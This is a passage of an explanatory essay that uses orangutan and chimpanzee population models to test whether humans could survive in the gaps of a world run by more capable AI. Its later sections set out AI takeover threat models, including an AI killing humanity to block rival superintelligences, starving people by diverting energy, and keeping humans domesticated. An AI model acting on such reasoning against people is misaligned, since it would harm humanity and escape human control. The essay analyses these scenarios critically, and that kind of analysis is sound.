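The most useful check on the worked example is a model of all of Borneo. *Capacity for recovery in Bornean orangutan populations when limiting offtake* (Seaman, Voigt and colleagues, 2024) simulated each of the three Bornean subspecies for 250 years, 50 times per scenario. The model followed only females, because males range so widely that a shortage of them is unlikely to limit births. "Offtake" means any removal of animals, whether by hunters, angry farmers or rescue teams.

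| Removed each year | Change in numbers after 250 years |
|---|---|
| none | up 123% to 159% |
| 1% | up 60% to 71% |
| 2% | down 73% to 79% |
| 4% | down more than 99% |
| 10% | extinct in every run |

With no removals, the modelled population grew by 80% to 82% in the first 50 years, or about 1.2% a year, so the 1% growth rate in the worked example is realistic. But removing 2% a year halves the population in about 69 years in the example, compared with roughly 120 years on average in the model. The decline is slower in the model because females breed faster when there is more room, while the example keeps the growth rate fixed.

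The model is probably optimistic for apes on farmland. Much of the growth comes from orangutans spreading into lowland forest they do not use now. Two of the subspecies expanded the area they occupied by 90% and 173% in the first 50 years, but a group in a fragment surrounded by crops has no such forest to spread into. Seaman and colleagues also assumed that uncrowded females breed every six years, which is at the fast end of the rates seen in the wild. They started with every suitable forest in the present range full, which gave 128,000 orangutans of the south-western subspecies, compared with CPSG's estimate of 38,200.

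In other models, populations can withstand less killing. CPSG rates populations of more than 1,000 as having good prospects if people remove fewer than 1% a year. For populations of about 300 to 600 it sets the limit at 0.5%, which for 310 animals means about three every two years. An older analysis, summarised in *Outcomes of orangutan wild-to-wild translocations reveal conservation and welfare risks*, found that human-caused deaths of 1% a year would wipe out orangutans in poorer habitats, and that slightly higher rates would do so even in good ones. Remnants among oil palm are more like the poorer habitats. By any of these standards, the 200 orangutans in the example could not withstand losing four a year, and losing two a year would be risky.

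The number of orangutans people kill each year is uncertain. Meijaard and colleagues interviewed villagers in Kalimantan, whose answers implied between 785 and 2,540 deaths a year. The share of the population killed depends on how many orangutans there are, and published totals differ by more than a factor of two. *Asian Great Ape Population Decline by Taxon, in Descending Order of Abundance* lists about 134,000 for Borneo, which would mean people kill 0.6% to 1.9% a year. CPSG's figures for the three subspecies add up to about 57,000, which would mean 1.4% to 4.4%. The species may be able to survive this killing if the larger total is right, but almost certainly can't if the smaller one is.

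Seaman and colleagues think people probably remove more than 5% of Borneo's orangutans each year. They base this estimate on recorded crimes against orangutans, so it depends heavily on the share of crimes that authorities detect. The estimate is 2% if authorities detect 6.2% of the crimes, and 10% if they detect only 1.2%.

The measured decline is consistent with a high rate of removal. The annex on Asian apes gives losses of 4.5% to 4.7% a year for the three subspecies of Bornean orangutan between 1999 and 2015, fast enough to halve a population in about 15 years. If removals alone caused this decline in a population that would otherwise grow by 1.2% a year, people would have to remove about 6% of the animals each year. Forest clearance accounts for some of the loss, so the true rate of removal is probably lower.

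### Small patches and corridors in oil palm

Many apes on farmland live in groups too small to last alone, so their future depends on movement between groups. Seaman, Voigt and colleagues (2021), in *Orangutan movement and population dynamics across human-modified landscapes*, modelled this for about 2,080 km² of reserves, logged forest and oil palm in southern Sabah, including the area where they had counted nests. They compared four plans for the land over 100 years. One of these, the certified plan, follows the industry standard of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, under which growers keep forest patches that score well on carbon, size and closeness to other forest.

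| Plan | Forest that remains | Females after 100 years | Of these, outside reserves | Dispersing females that die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land sparing | strict reserves only | 445 | fewer than 1 | 46% |
| Uncertified | also steep slopes and 20-metre strips beside rivers | 450 | 20 | 44% |
| Certified | also patches the standard protects | 612 | 181 | 36% |
| Conservation enhanced | larger patches and 45-metre river strips | 645 | 214 | 35% |

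Narrow strips along rivers barely changed ape numbers. They encouraged females to travel, but the females had almost nowhere to settle, and three patches they did occupy never produced a successful migrant. Such patches are population sinks, which take in animals but don't produce enough to replace them. Larger patches helped much more. Under the certified plan, 30% of the females that set out settled in a new patch, compared with 13% under land sparing.

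Conservationists usually use "land sparing" to mean farming some land more intensively so that large areas can stay wild. The plan given that name in the model clears everything outside the strict reserves and adds no forest elsewhere in return, so its poor result is not evidence against land sparing in the usual sense.

The benefit of the patches also depends on how many of the orangutans in them are female. Seaman and colleagues assumed that half of the orangutans in large forests were female, but in the patches they counted all 0.82 orangutans per km² as female, reasoning that residents there probably are. If half were male, the certified plan would have roughly 90 females outside reserves instead of 181, and its lead over land sparing would shrink from 167 females to about 76.

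The results also depended on how dangerous travel was. The model divides the land into 30-metre squares and gives a female a 0.1% chance of dying at each step. The team chose this low figure because people in the area seldom hunt orangutans. At that rate, 82% of females would survive a straight journey of 6 kilometres, about 200 steps. At 1% per step, only 13% would survive, and the population under the most generous plan was 12% smaller. The drop was small because few females travel, but the higher risk would matter more to a patch that needed newcomers to survive.

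Small patches matter much less across Borneo as a whole. When Seaman and colleagues removed every fragment of 5,000 hectares or less from the island-wide model, the final population was only about 4% smaller on average. Those fragments make up 4.3% of the suitable forest, so the drop is roughly proportional to their area. Removing them also made movement harder. In the north-eastern subspecies, the share of dispersing females that settled in a new patch fell from 14% to 9%. Changes in killing had far larger effects than removing fragments, so a company that protects forest patches but lets its workers hunt will probably not save its orangutans.

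### Kinabatangan

The orangutans along the Kinabatangan river are the best test of these models, because oil palm has already broken up their forest and people there mostly leave them alone. CPSG put the population of the lower Kinabatangan at about 1,500, or 1,082 by a map-based method, and described it as stable to declining. It rated the population's long-term prospects as high without threats, and as good if the forest can still support more than 500 animals and people remove less than 1% of the population a year, which would be at most 15 animals.

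That high rating is less secure than it looks, because CPSG inferred it from general models of Bornean populations instead of modelling Kinabatangan separately, and it applies only "if not fragmented". In the models, fragmentation by itself made little difference to large populations, but the size of the resulting groups matters. If the 1,500 orangutans lived in ten groups of 150 that never exchanged animals, each group would be only a little above the minimum viable size.

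Field observations suggest that the groups are not completely cut off. A 2021 study led by Marc Ancrenaz reported that some female orangutans stayed in remnant forest among oil palm long enough for their young to grow up and establish their own ranges elsewhere. Observers also saw orangutans use fragments to travel between larger forests, and some animals had survived in these landscapes for more than 20 years. These observations are much better evidence than a nest count because they include successful breeding, but they don't show how many females fail to breed or what share of the young find a place to settle. A 2022 study led by Felicity Oram left it unclear whether the scattered groups would remain viable in the long term.

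Most of the smaller groups would need outside help. CPSG calculated that adding one young adult female about every 35 years would make a population of 50 viable, and that a population of 20 would need one every 13 years. Even these few females would have to arrive and breed, and female orangutans rarely move far on their own. If people move them, the translocation study counts that as a loss to the population they leave.

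### What DNA can show about isolation

Small isolated groups lose genetic variety because relatives end up mating and because some gene variants disappear by chance. Geneticists describe the speed of this with the effective population size, *Ne*, the number of animals in an idealised population that would lose variety at the same rate. It is usually well below the actual count, since not every animal breeds. The share of variety left after *t* generations is:

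share left = (1 − 1 ÷ 2*Ne*)^*t*

According to CPSG, a population needs at least 200 orangutans to keep 90% of its genetic variety for 500 years, or about 20 generations. The standard formula for this loss gives the same result when the effective population size (*Ne*) is about 95, roughly half the count. At that ratio, an isolated group of 50 has an *Ne* of about 24. It would keep 66% of its variety after 500 years, but would still have 96% after two generations, or 50 years.

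Most of the large-scale clearing on Borneo has happened since the 1970s, so a group cut off by plantations has usually been alone for less than two generations. It would have lost little genetic variety in that time, so normal variety in a fragment today is not evidence that the group is still connected to others. Some of the variety may also be left over from much larger populations in the past.

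Isolation has visible effects where it has lasted longer. *Apes and agriculture* reports that apes in reserves surrounded by farmland can become inbred and face a higher risk of extinction, and that researchers have shown this in orangutans. Rivers and mountains have separated orangutans on Borneo for so long that biologists recognise three subspecies, which makes it harder to tell how much of the difference between two groups is recent.

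DNA can also show which sex moves between groups. Animals inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers, and males inherit the Y chromosome only from their fathers. If two groups share Y chromosomes but have different mitochondrial DNA, males have been moving between them and females have not. Orangutans tend to follow this pattern, so a group can be genetically connected to others and still shrink because it has too few breeding females.

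### The decline at Bossou

Isolation affects chimpanzees differently because females, not males, move between groups. The Bossou group had about 20 members when primatologists began regular study in 1976 and stayed near that size for more than 25 years. A flu-like epidemic in late 2003 killed five. The group fell to as few as 12 during the papaya study, and the latest estimate is seven.

Isolation, which the IUCN's ape database lists as a key threat, leaves the group short of females. When a daughter moves away and no female arrives from another community to replace her, the group also loses the young she would have borne, and the remaining females grow old. The epidemic then did damage from which a larger or better connected group might have recovered. How much each cause contributed can't be determined from a single group, because there is nothing to compare it with.

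Bossou is the most difficult case for the view that tolerance is enough. For more than 25 years, the group seemed to show that chimpanzees could live among farms. It probably already had an extinction debt during that time, though nobody could have been certain from the counts alone.

### The case for optimism

Some apes breed and move through farmland where nobody hunts them, as they do at Kinabatangan and Bulindi. Mitani and colleagues conclude that great apes can survive on modified land when people do not hunt or harass them, and the disease-risk paper reaches much the same conclusion about orangutans in plantation forest. In the model without removals, the Bornean orangutan population nearly doubles in 50 years. On this view, killing is the main problem, and people could stop it without giving up their farms.

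The argument has merit because killing has a larger effect than anything else in the models, but it depends on several conditions holding at once. One is that removals stay below about 1% a year, and below 0.5% in small populations. In a group of 200, that means losing no more than one animal a year to hunters, angry farmers, traffic and rescue teams combined, which is hard to achieve where thousands of people live.

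Groups also need neighbours. Seaman and colleagues concluded from their nest counts in Sabah that forest patches alone cannot maintain viable populations, though they may connect larger populations. Apes in a patch between two large reserves have much better prospects than those in an isolated patch like Bossou.

Movement between patches is the least certain part of the models. Researchers have studied female orangutans mostly in undisturbed forest, so the modellers relied partly on expert judgement about how females cross plantations. Seaman and colleagues describe the island-wide model as fairly robust to errors in these values, but they varied most of them by only about 5%, and the estimated risks could easily be wrong by more than that. In the earlier Sabah model, they changed the risk of dying by a factor of ten, and the results shifted noticeably.

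Finally, the groups can last only if the forest patches remain. According to the Sabah study, patches could sustain orangutans for at least 40 years, longer than the 25 to 30 years that a stand of oil palm is productive. But that productive period is little more than one orangutan generation. When growers replant, they can restore forest or clear what is left. By then, a female born in a patch in the year of planting will probably have had only two infants.

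## The argument that humans could live in the gaps of an AI world

Oil palm growers who replant an estate may settle the fate of the orangutans in its forest patches without ever thinking about them. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) expect humans to end up in a comparable position, as the weaker party beside systems more capable than they are, and believe that humans would still get by. On this view, humans could live on space and resources that the AI had no use for, much as some animals live on what humans leave over. Biologists call the set of conditions and resources on which a species can live its niche, so this is the niche argument. It needs four premises:

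1. Weaker species persist beside humans.
2. They persist because human activity leaves them usable space and by-products, and because removing them would cost people more than tolerating them.
3. A world run by AI would leave humans space and by-products in the same way, and humans would again be cheaper to tolerate than to remove.
4. Humans are more flexible than apes, so they would cope at least as well.

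Studies of apes can test whether and why weaker species persist beside humans, and how much flexibility helps them. But the third premise depends on what AI systems would use land and energy for, which these studies cannot show.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Brennan-Marquez defends a version of the argument in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's, whose goals diverge from human goals. Many experts expect such a system to use its power against humans. Brennan-Marquez thinks it is more likely to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, because those are the usual outcomes when agents with different goals share a world.

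Brennan-Marquez uses bees as an example of cooperation. Humans could wipe them out, but bees pollinate crops, so people have a reason to keep them alive and even protect them. An AGI might likewise find humans useful, or keep them in case they become useful later. His example of avoidance is jellyfish. They sting swimmers, and swimmers sometimes kill them, but people find it easier to swim elsewhere than to exterminate them. He adds that destroying an opponent tends to get harder as the fight goes on, because the survivors retaliate. Plankton are his example of indifference, since people hardly ever think about them, and he considers this the most plausible model for AGI and humans.

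He accepts that indifference can be deadly. Humans have been indifferent to many rainforest species, which are much worse off for it, and an AGI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would doom civilisation without bearing it any ill will. But an AGI that cared only about making art or mastering the board game Go might leave humans alone.

To show that such peaceful outcomes are normal, Brennan-Marquez points out that humans avoid or ignore far more species in the oceans than all the mammal species they have ever dealt with. That is true but proves little, because most of those species, unlike apes, have never had anything people wanted. The companies that plant oil palm on Borneo are mostly indifferent to orangutans in the sense he describes, but they want the same lowland forest. People can also want an animal dead. A bee is worth more to a farmer alive, but the most common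 reason people in Kalimantan gave for killing orangutans was to eat them.

Brennan-Marquez also argues that greater capability would not make disaster more likely, because it would make avoiding or helping humans easier as well as removing them. The history of the orangutan allows a rough check of this argument. According to *Rewilding the tropics, and other conservation translocations strategies*, orangutans once lived from southern China to Java, but by historical times only in dense rainforest with few people. The World Economic Forum's *Orangutans have learnt to coexist with humans for 70,000 years* (2018), written by researchers who reviewed the evidence, dates a steep decline to around 20,000 years ago. Declines coincide with the arrival of humans and with better hunting weapons, first projectiles and later blowguns and guns. Despite the headline, the researchers conclude that ancient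 humans nearly wiped the orangutan out. Climate probably contributed, and some biologists think it was the main cause.

If the researchers are right, for most of that time each increase in human capability made things worse for orangutans. Human capability has only recently helped apes as well, through parks, research and the tourism that pays for gorilla protection in Rwanda. So Brennan-Marquez has a point that capability does not determine the outcome by itself. But it helped apes only once some people wanted them alive, and it had made killing them easier long before that.

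### Niches for people

A different route to the same conclusion comes from Schnurer (2024), in *How to Survive and Thrive in the AI Apocalypse*, an essay for *The Hedgehog Review*, a journal about culture. He calls the fear of machines displacing humans misconceived, because even an ecosystem with a dominant predator has other niches. Bacteria, dogs and maize, he writes, have all got humans to do their work for them. He does not claim to know what AI will become, so he sets out four possibilities and finds a place for humans in each:

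| What AI might turn out to be | What humans could still do |
|---|---|
| More of the same: better fakes and more false information | Tell true from false, and vouch for sources people can trust |
| A prediction machine | Notice biases in its data, and take risks that it would not |
| A system that improves as it goes | Keep learning, and exploit a stronger rival's weak points |
| An all-knowing authority | Offer intuition, faith and other insight that logic does not reach |

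He illustrates the third with the boxer Muhammad Ali, who beat the stronger George Foreman in 1974 by leaning on the ropes until Foreman had tired himself out punching.

Unlike the niches of farmland apes, these depend on customers. A chimpanzee can simply take a mango, but someone who vouches for sources needs people willing to pay. If the customers are other humans, they must have an income or land from somewhere else. If they are AI systems, the niche lasts only as long as humans do the job better, and Schnurer concedes that AI might learn to imitate intuition too. His claim that a bold gambler could beat a machine that only weighs the odds is also shaky. That can happen on a lucky night, but with the same information, bold gamblers as a group would win less on average than a machine that always chose the bet with the highest expected return.

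Dogs and maize are not very encouraging models for humans living beside advanced AI. Maize cannot spread its own seed and would soon disappear without farmers, and people decide which dogs breed. Both became numerous by becoming wholly dependent on people's continued interest in them.

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article in Scientific American, makes the case more cautiously. Bacteria survived the evolution of large animals and plants. Some still live much as they did before, and others moved into animals' guts. Machines need neither oxygen nor organic food, so perhaps people could persuade them to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to humans. But the article also warns that competition could push an AI-run state to dispense with its humans.

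### Where western chimpanzees have lasted

Some great apes still live beside humans, so the premise that weaker species persist is true of them in that limited sense, but their numbers may not be stable. Researchers had repeated surveys of western chimpanzees from 20 sites, and populations seemed stable at three.

In *Characteristics of Positive Deviants in Western Chimpanzee Populations*, Heinicke, Mundry and colleagues (2019) studied what "positive deviants" have in common, meaning places where chimpanzees do much better than in similar places. They combined 52 nest surveys conducted in nine countries between 2001 and 2015, which covered 17,109 stretches of walked line. More than 90% of the stretches had no nests. The researchers gathered data on climate, vegetation, slope, people, roads, poverty and hunting taboos for each stretch, used a statistical model to find which of these were associated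 with chimpanzee density, and compared conditions across 66 sites.

Chimpanzees seemed to persist in rainforest with little human impact, on steep land, and in places where taboos against hunting them were common and human impact was low. The largest populations today live in places of this last kind, mostly outside officially protected areas.

None of these describes chimpanzees thriving among dense human activity. Chimpanzees in rainforest with few people hardly live beside humans, and steep land is hard for people to use. Even the taboos are associated with low human impact, so the study can't show how much a taboo would achieve where people are numerous. Bossou has both a strong taboo and many people nearby, and its group has shrunk to about seven.

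The study compares different places at a single time, and an area where people refuse to hunt chimpanzees may differ from its neighbours in ways the team did not measure. Surveyors also tend to go where they expect to find apes. But the sample covers the whole range of the subspecies, which makes it much better evidence than the handful of famous field sites.

### Skill or tolerance

Apes might survive among people because they are good at living near us, or because people let them. The niche argument depends on skill explaining much of their survival, since humans are cleverer than apes and should then do better in the gaps of an AI world. If apes instead survive because people let them, human survival in those gaps would depend on whether an AI let us live there.

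The best evidence for skill comes from Sebitoli, where chimpanzees enter a guarded maize field after dark and seem calmer there at night than by day. *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions* notes that flexible behaviour may be especially valuable to species that live long and breed slowly. A mouse population can adapt by natural selection over a few years, but an orangutan population cannot, so individual orangutans have to learn. But the review also notes that animals near people may have learned to live there, or may be the bold or adaptable few who remained when the others left or died. Observers who arrive later would see capable animals in both cases.

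Learning is also a poor defence against guns. According to *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present*, orangutans have little chance to learn that people are dangerous, because they live mostly alone and seldom see another orangutan shot. They are also large and slow, so a hunter who spots one will probably kill it. Chimpanzees live in groups, so they have more chances to learn from one another's deaths. This may explain why hunted chimpanzees are so shy, but their numbers have still fallen.

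Heinicke and colleagues come close to testing whether chimpanzees survive through their own skill or through human tolerance, since all the chimpanzees in their study belong to one subspecies. Communities differ in their habits, but there is no reason to think the cleverer ones happen to live where people have taboos. If skill decided how well chimpanzees did, the taboos should not matter much, yet the largest populations live where taboos are common.

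*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Indicate Mammalian Abundance Across Broad Spatial Scales*, a more recent study, supports the same point less directly. It compared how often researchers detected chimpanzees with how many other mammal species lived at the same sites. In protected areas, sites with more chimpanzees had more mammal species. Outside protected areas, sites with more chimpanzees probably had fewer. Hunting taboos could produce this pattern by protecting chimpanzees but not other mammals, such as antelope, and the study lists these taboos as one condition under which chimpanzees can do well outside protected areas. But many of the unprotected sites were small, isolated patches in West Africa, which alone may explain the result.

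About 24,000 people live inside Cantanhez National Park in Guinea-Bissau, and Bersacola and colleagues attribute the chimpanzees' presence there to both connected habitat and low persecution. Cultural and religious beliefs keep people from eating chimpanzees, though some people capture them to sell as pets. According to *Breaking Through Disciplinary Barriers*, a study of the park's Nalu people and chimpanzees, they have developed a degree of mutual tolerance. The chimpanzees have changed what they eat as people changed what they planted. The Nalu have moved away from using rifles, and some say they deliberately spare the wild trees that chimpanzees feed on.

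The chimpanzees at Cantanhez help themselves by keeping away from villages and using the forest at different hours than people do. But these habits protect them from occasional trouble with neighbours who mostly don't want to kill them, and nobody has shown that the same habits would protect them from neighbours who did. Seaman and colleagues similarly write that keeping forest fragments is unlikely to be enough for the orangutans they studied in Sabah unless law enforcement ends persecution. Whether apes can live near people at all depends mostly on whether people tolerate them, though the apes' skill seems to affect how well they live once they are tolerated.

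### The cost of removing an ape

The second premise is appealing. People have little reason to exterminate harmless animals, so those that demand little of people should be safe. Some evidence supports this. In Sierra Leone, chimpanzees use swamps that farmers leave uncultivated, and in Guinea-Bissau they eat the fruit of wild oil palms. Steep slopes also give them refuge.

However, much of what farmland apes eat is food that farmers grow for themselves, such as mangoes, papaya and maize, rather than a by-product. Apes that eat these crops are taking something people value. The unused land is also only temporarily unused. According to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, more than 10% of western chimpanzees live on land that governments or companies have marked out for large infrastructure projects. A swamp that nobody farms may become worth draining when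 rice prices rise or someone buys a pump.

Killing an ape also takes very little effort. A few men with dogs can do it, and people at Bulindi discussed doing so. They held back mostly because of the law, a taboo, the fear of bad luck or the belief that chimpanzees keep monkeys out of the gardens. None of these is the kind of practical obstacle the premise requires, since each depends on what people believe or value and can change within a generation.

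No one in Kalimantan decided to remove the orangutans. Villagers killed them one at a time, companies cleared one concession after another, and numbers fell. This is a deeper problem for the premise, which assumes that people would weigh the trouble of removing the apes against the trouble of tolerating them and choose the lesser. In poorer forest, losing 1% a year is enough to wipe orangutans out, and *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan* argues that this species probably lived in forest of that kind. In a group of 100, a 1% loss is one animal a year, which a single hunter could kill without noticing the effect.

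Slow-breeding animals can die out through losses too small for anyone to think about, unless someone works to prevent those losses. Whether extermination would be worth the trouble therefore matters less than it seems.

### Which animals do well beside people

Rats and raccoons could reasonably replace apes as the model, since they live in cities in huge numbers although people trap and poison them. The choice of species largely determines the answer, and some animal fits almost any view of the future. A more useful question is which traits separate the animals that thrive from those that decline, and which of those traits humans have.

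| Animal | Births to each female | Diet | How people treat it | Trend beside people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | several litters a year | almost anything | poison and traps | thrives |
| Raccoon | one litter a year, often of three or four | almost anything | trap it or put up with it | thrives |
| Chimpanzee | one infant every five or six years | mainly ripe fruit | varies from reverence to hunting | declines |
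| Orangutan | one infant every six to nine years | fruit, with bark and leaves in lean times | legal protection, often ignored | declines |

Breeding speed probably matters most. If people killed 2% of a town's raccoons each year, the survivors would replace them by the next autumn. In the Borneo model, the same rate of loss cut orangutan numbers by about three-quarters over 250 years. The second premise of the niche argument does hold for rats. Cities have failed for centuries to get rid of them because rats breed faster than people can afford to kill them.

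Size also affects an animal's chances of survival. A large animal needs more food and land, is easier to find, and supplies more meat. *Rewilding the tropics* notes that biologists expect large, slow-breeding animals to be especially vulnerable to hunting. Plankton are a reassuring comparison largely because they are tiny, reproduce in days, and eat nothing that people would otherwise eat.

A varied diet helps an animal get through a bad season but does not protect it from hunters. Orangutans prefer fruit but can live on many poorer plant foods, and they once lived across much of mainland Asia, so they can evidently cope with a wide range of habitats. Their range still collapsed. Seaman and colleagues report that Bornean orangutans have a more flexible diet than Sumatran ones, which did not prevent the heavy losses on Borneo.

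A broader study suggests that fewer kinds of population can last near people. *The diversity of resilience patterns of natural populations* (2026) compared how well 956 wild populations of plants and animals could withstand shocks and recover from them. Populations near heavy human activity were not more resilient, as the researchers had expected them to be, and they had a narrower range of ways of coping. Among the 47 animal species in the data, those able to travel far were no more resilient than the others. These results are correlations across very different organisms, so they can't be used to predict what would happen to any one species. They do give a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the animals that live in a city, since these may be the few that could tolerate it.

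The last trait on the list is fear. People are less willing to tolerate animals they think are dangerous, and a single chimpanzee attack can turn a village against all chimpanzees. An AI would have more reason to fear humans than humans have to fear apes, because humans could build another AI. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues in a footnote that dismantling humanity would be easier than building surveillance that could catch every attempt to create a competing superintelligence.

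A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* disputes this for a very powerful AI. The commenter thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend less than a trillionth of its resources on guarding against humans and keep the chance of serious trouble below one in a billion. The commenter gives no calculation for these guesses, but the general point seems right, because guarding against a much weaker party takes a smaller share of resources as the gap in power widens. The commenter accepts that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weaker AI to win a conflict. On that view, humans would be in most danger while the AI was strong enough to beat them but still had something to fear from them.

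By these traits, humans look much more like apes than raccoons. They are large, and a threat to anyone they oppose. They also breed slowly. Even in the fastest-growing countries, the population rises by only a few per cent a year, with the help of modern medicine and imported food. That is somewhat faster than the 1.2% or so that the Borneo model gives for orangutans left in peace, but far slower than raccoon populations can grow. But humans eat almost anything, and their population of about eight billion puts them in far less danger of dying out by chance than any ape.

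### A single case of dominance

Some people doubt that we can learn anything about AI from the comparison with apes, because humans are the only species that has ever dominated the others in this way. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post that its author calls "underinformed musings", objects that the usual analogy rests on this one case. Chimpanzees are smarter than lions and leopards, yet they live beside them, do not reshape the land to their own purposes, and quite often get killed. If intelligence generally decided such contests, chimpanzees should win them. The author knows of no pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it, and suspects that a threshold separates humans from other animals. On this view, it is an open question whether another threshold lies between humans and AI.

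*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) extends the doubt to much longer periods. Cyanobacteria, which are single-celled photosynthetic organisms, have existed for roughly three billion years and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, compared with about 300,000 years for humans. Mass extinctions have not favoured clever species. Klotz concludes that nobody has yet shown that general intelligence helps a species to last.

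Even if that is so, horseshoe crabs lasted all that time without a species that could drain their beaches, so their survival is little evidence of how weaker species fare once such a species exists. Klotz accepts that among humans, groups with better technology tend to prevail over groups with worse technology within decades or centuries.

Several replies to the forum post try to say what the threshold was. The most common answer is that humans accumulate knowledge across generations, while most of what a chimpanzee discovers is lost when it dies. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, holds a similar view and finds it reassuring. He calls the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans a step from zero to one, which nothing can repeat. An AI could know more than humans or learn faster, but humans would already have what chimpanzees lack.

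Others in the thread expect differences of degree to be large enough. They point out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas an AI could copy itself in minutes, and that one system could be an expert in every field at once. The contests between human groups that Klotz mentions support them. Both sides had language and accumulated knowledge, but the better-equipped side usually won, so one group can lose its land to another without a difference in kind between them.

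The orangutan's decline may also show when the threshold came. One reply in the thread cites the view that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies giving them real power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. But if hunters did cause much of the orangutan's decline 20,000 years ago, they were powerful enough to eliminate a great ape from most of a continent before anyone farmed or wrote. That fits better with another commenter's view that the threshold was having weapons better than any other animal's, and that a bow and arrow would be enough.

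The thread also includes a more formal objection, from the theory of animal conflict. In the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, two animals compete for something worth *V*. A Hawk fights and a Dove gives way. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or suffering an injury that costs *C*. If injury costs more than the prize is worth, the population settles at a mixture in which

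share of Hawks = *V* ÷ *C*

In the Hawk-Dove game, if a prize is worth 10 points and an injury loses 40, only a quarter of the animals are Hawks, which fight for the prize, and most contests end without a fight. This restraint doesn't depend on kindness, so perhaps an AI would show it towards humans.

But the game assumes that both sides are equally likely to win. Suppose instead that the stronger side wins with probability *p*. On average it does better to fight than to give way whenever

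*p* > *C* ÷ (*V* + *C*)

In the example, a party gains from fighting, on average, only if its chance of winning is above 0.8. At even odds it loses an average of 15, but if it wins 99 times in 100 it gains an average of 9.5. So the restraint that keeps stags from killing each other disappears once the sides are unequal enough, unless the weaker one can badly harm the winner.

The commenter answers with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly commits to going straight can beat a much cleverer opponent, whose best choice is then to swerve. This would work for humans only if they could threaten something that an AI could not easily prevent. Apes can't make such a threat, since a dangerous chimpanzee has mostly given people nearby a reason to get rid of it.

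### Humans as the weaker party

Humans have advantages beside AI that apes have never had beside humans, the largest being that humans design the AI. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines ants that had somehow made humans serve them, but stresses that the analogy breaks down because people create AI, while ants had no part in creating humans. Engineers can at least try to build systems whose goals include human welfare, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would want.

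Conitzer doubts that the weaker party could use this advantage fully even if the AI obeyed. In one of his scenarios, the ants have made humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so the humans breed anteaters on vast farms to release and spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and no one could explain to them what an anteater farm is. In another, humans are allowed only to give the ants information, and the ants die of a fungus because they cannot understand infectious disease. He uses these scenarios to argue that people's concepts may be too limited to direct a superintelligence sensibly. His worry applies to an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants, though, and he says that many researchers may have a smaller gap in mind.

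Humans, unlike apes, can also talk and bargain. The agreements that protect apes are made between people, such as the one that shares gorilla tourism money with Rwandan villages, but an AI could ask humans what they would accept and offer it. Bargaining would help humans reach a deal, but it would not do much to improve the terms, which would depend on what humans had to offer and how much the AI would lose in a fight. If an AI could remove humans by using 1% of its resources, and had no other reason to care about them, it would gain nothing from leaving them more than about 1%.

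Law and land ownership may protect humans better than chimpanzees, which own no land, but property rights depend on courts and police, made up of other people, to enforce them. National laws protect great apes too, yet people have gone on killing them. An important difference is that humans would write their laws before they became the weaker party and could build AI systems to respect them. Whether those laws then held would depend on whether the systems kept obeying them voluntarily or people had the power to make them.

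Humans are worse placed than apes in how they get their food. Chimpanzees at Sebitoli eat mostly from wild trees and would survive if every farmer left. Most people eat food that depends on fertiliser, fuel, machinery and transport, all of which take energy and land that an AI might also want. Klotz puts the human population 70,000 years ago, when everyone lived on wild food, at perhaps a few hundred thousand, compared with more than eight billion now. An AI that diverted energy from fertiliser factories could starve many people without harming any of them directly.

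Humans are certainly more flexible than apes, since people live in deserts, tundra and rainforest, and no single ape species could live in all three. But that flexibility depends mostly on what a society knows and the tools it can make. One commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's accounts of European explorers dying where local hunter-gatherers lived comfortably. The commenter adds that most people alive today would die quickly if they had to live as their distant ancestors did without someone to teach them. Henrich also describes isolated societies that forgot how to build boats or other complex tools once their numbers fell too low. Chimpanzee communities seem to lose traditions such as nut cracking in a similar way when people break up their forests. A few million humans scattered through the gaps of an AI economy might therefore be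 much less adaptable than eight billion connected ones.

### What would count as survival

The argument's plausibility depends heavily on what its supporters mean by survival. If they mean only that some humans persist somewhere, western chimpanzees have survived by that standard, though their population fell by 80% in 24 years. The same proportional loss would leave 1.6 billion people, so humanity would be in no immediate danger of extinction, but 6.4 billion people would be gone. Few people who find the niche argument reassuring can mean survival in this sense.

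A viable human population is a stricter standard, requiring enough people to replace themselves over centuries and to maintain the knowledge they depend on. As with apes, the adults could look healthy while the population carried an extinction debt, meaning it was already on course to die out. People with food and shelter but no way to grow more food if their supply stopped might live comfortably for decades, even though their situation could not last.

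Coexistence would require even more, since both sides would have to find the risks of sharing the Earth bearable. Stuart Russell's gorilla problem goes further because it is about humans keeping control, while the niche argument assumes from the start that they lose it. Brennan-Marquez says that an AGI might keep humans in something like domestication, and that this need not be a catastrophe, since Bengal cats seem better off for not having to look for food. His view could accept an AI that fed and housed people well and decided how many children they had, but those people would have lost the control that concerns Russell.

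## Whether an AI economy would leave humans room

The niche argument's third premise is that a world run by AI would leave humans usable space and by-products. No such world exists to observe, so researchers have only the general theory of competition between species, some models and economic arguments about AI, and a few years of data on AI's effects on electricity and jobs.

### Competitive exclusion

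In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in a flask with a shared food supply, and one of them died out. Biologists call it competitive exclusion when one species disappears because another makes fuller use of the resources both need.

The usual way to describe such competition is a set of equations that Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Hernández-García, López and colleagues (2009), in *Species competition*, write them for any number of species. For humans (*H*) and AI (*A*) alone, they are:

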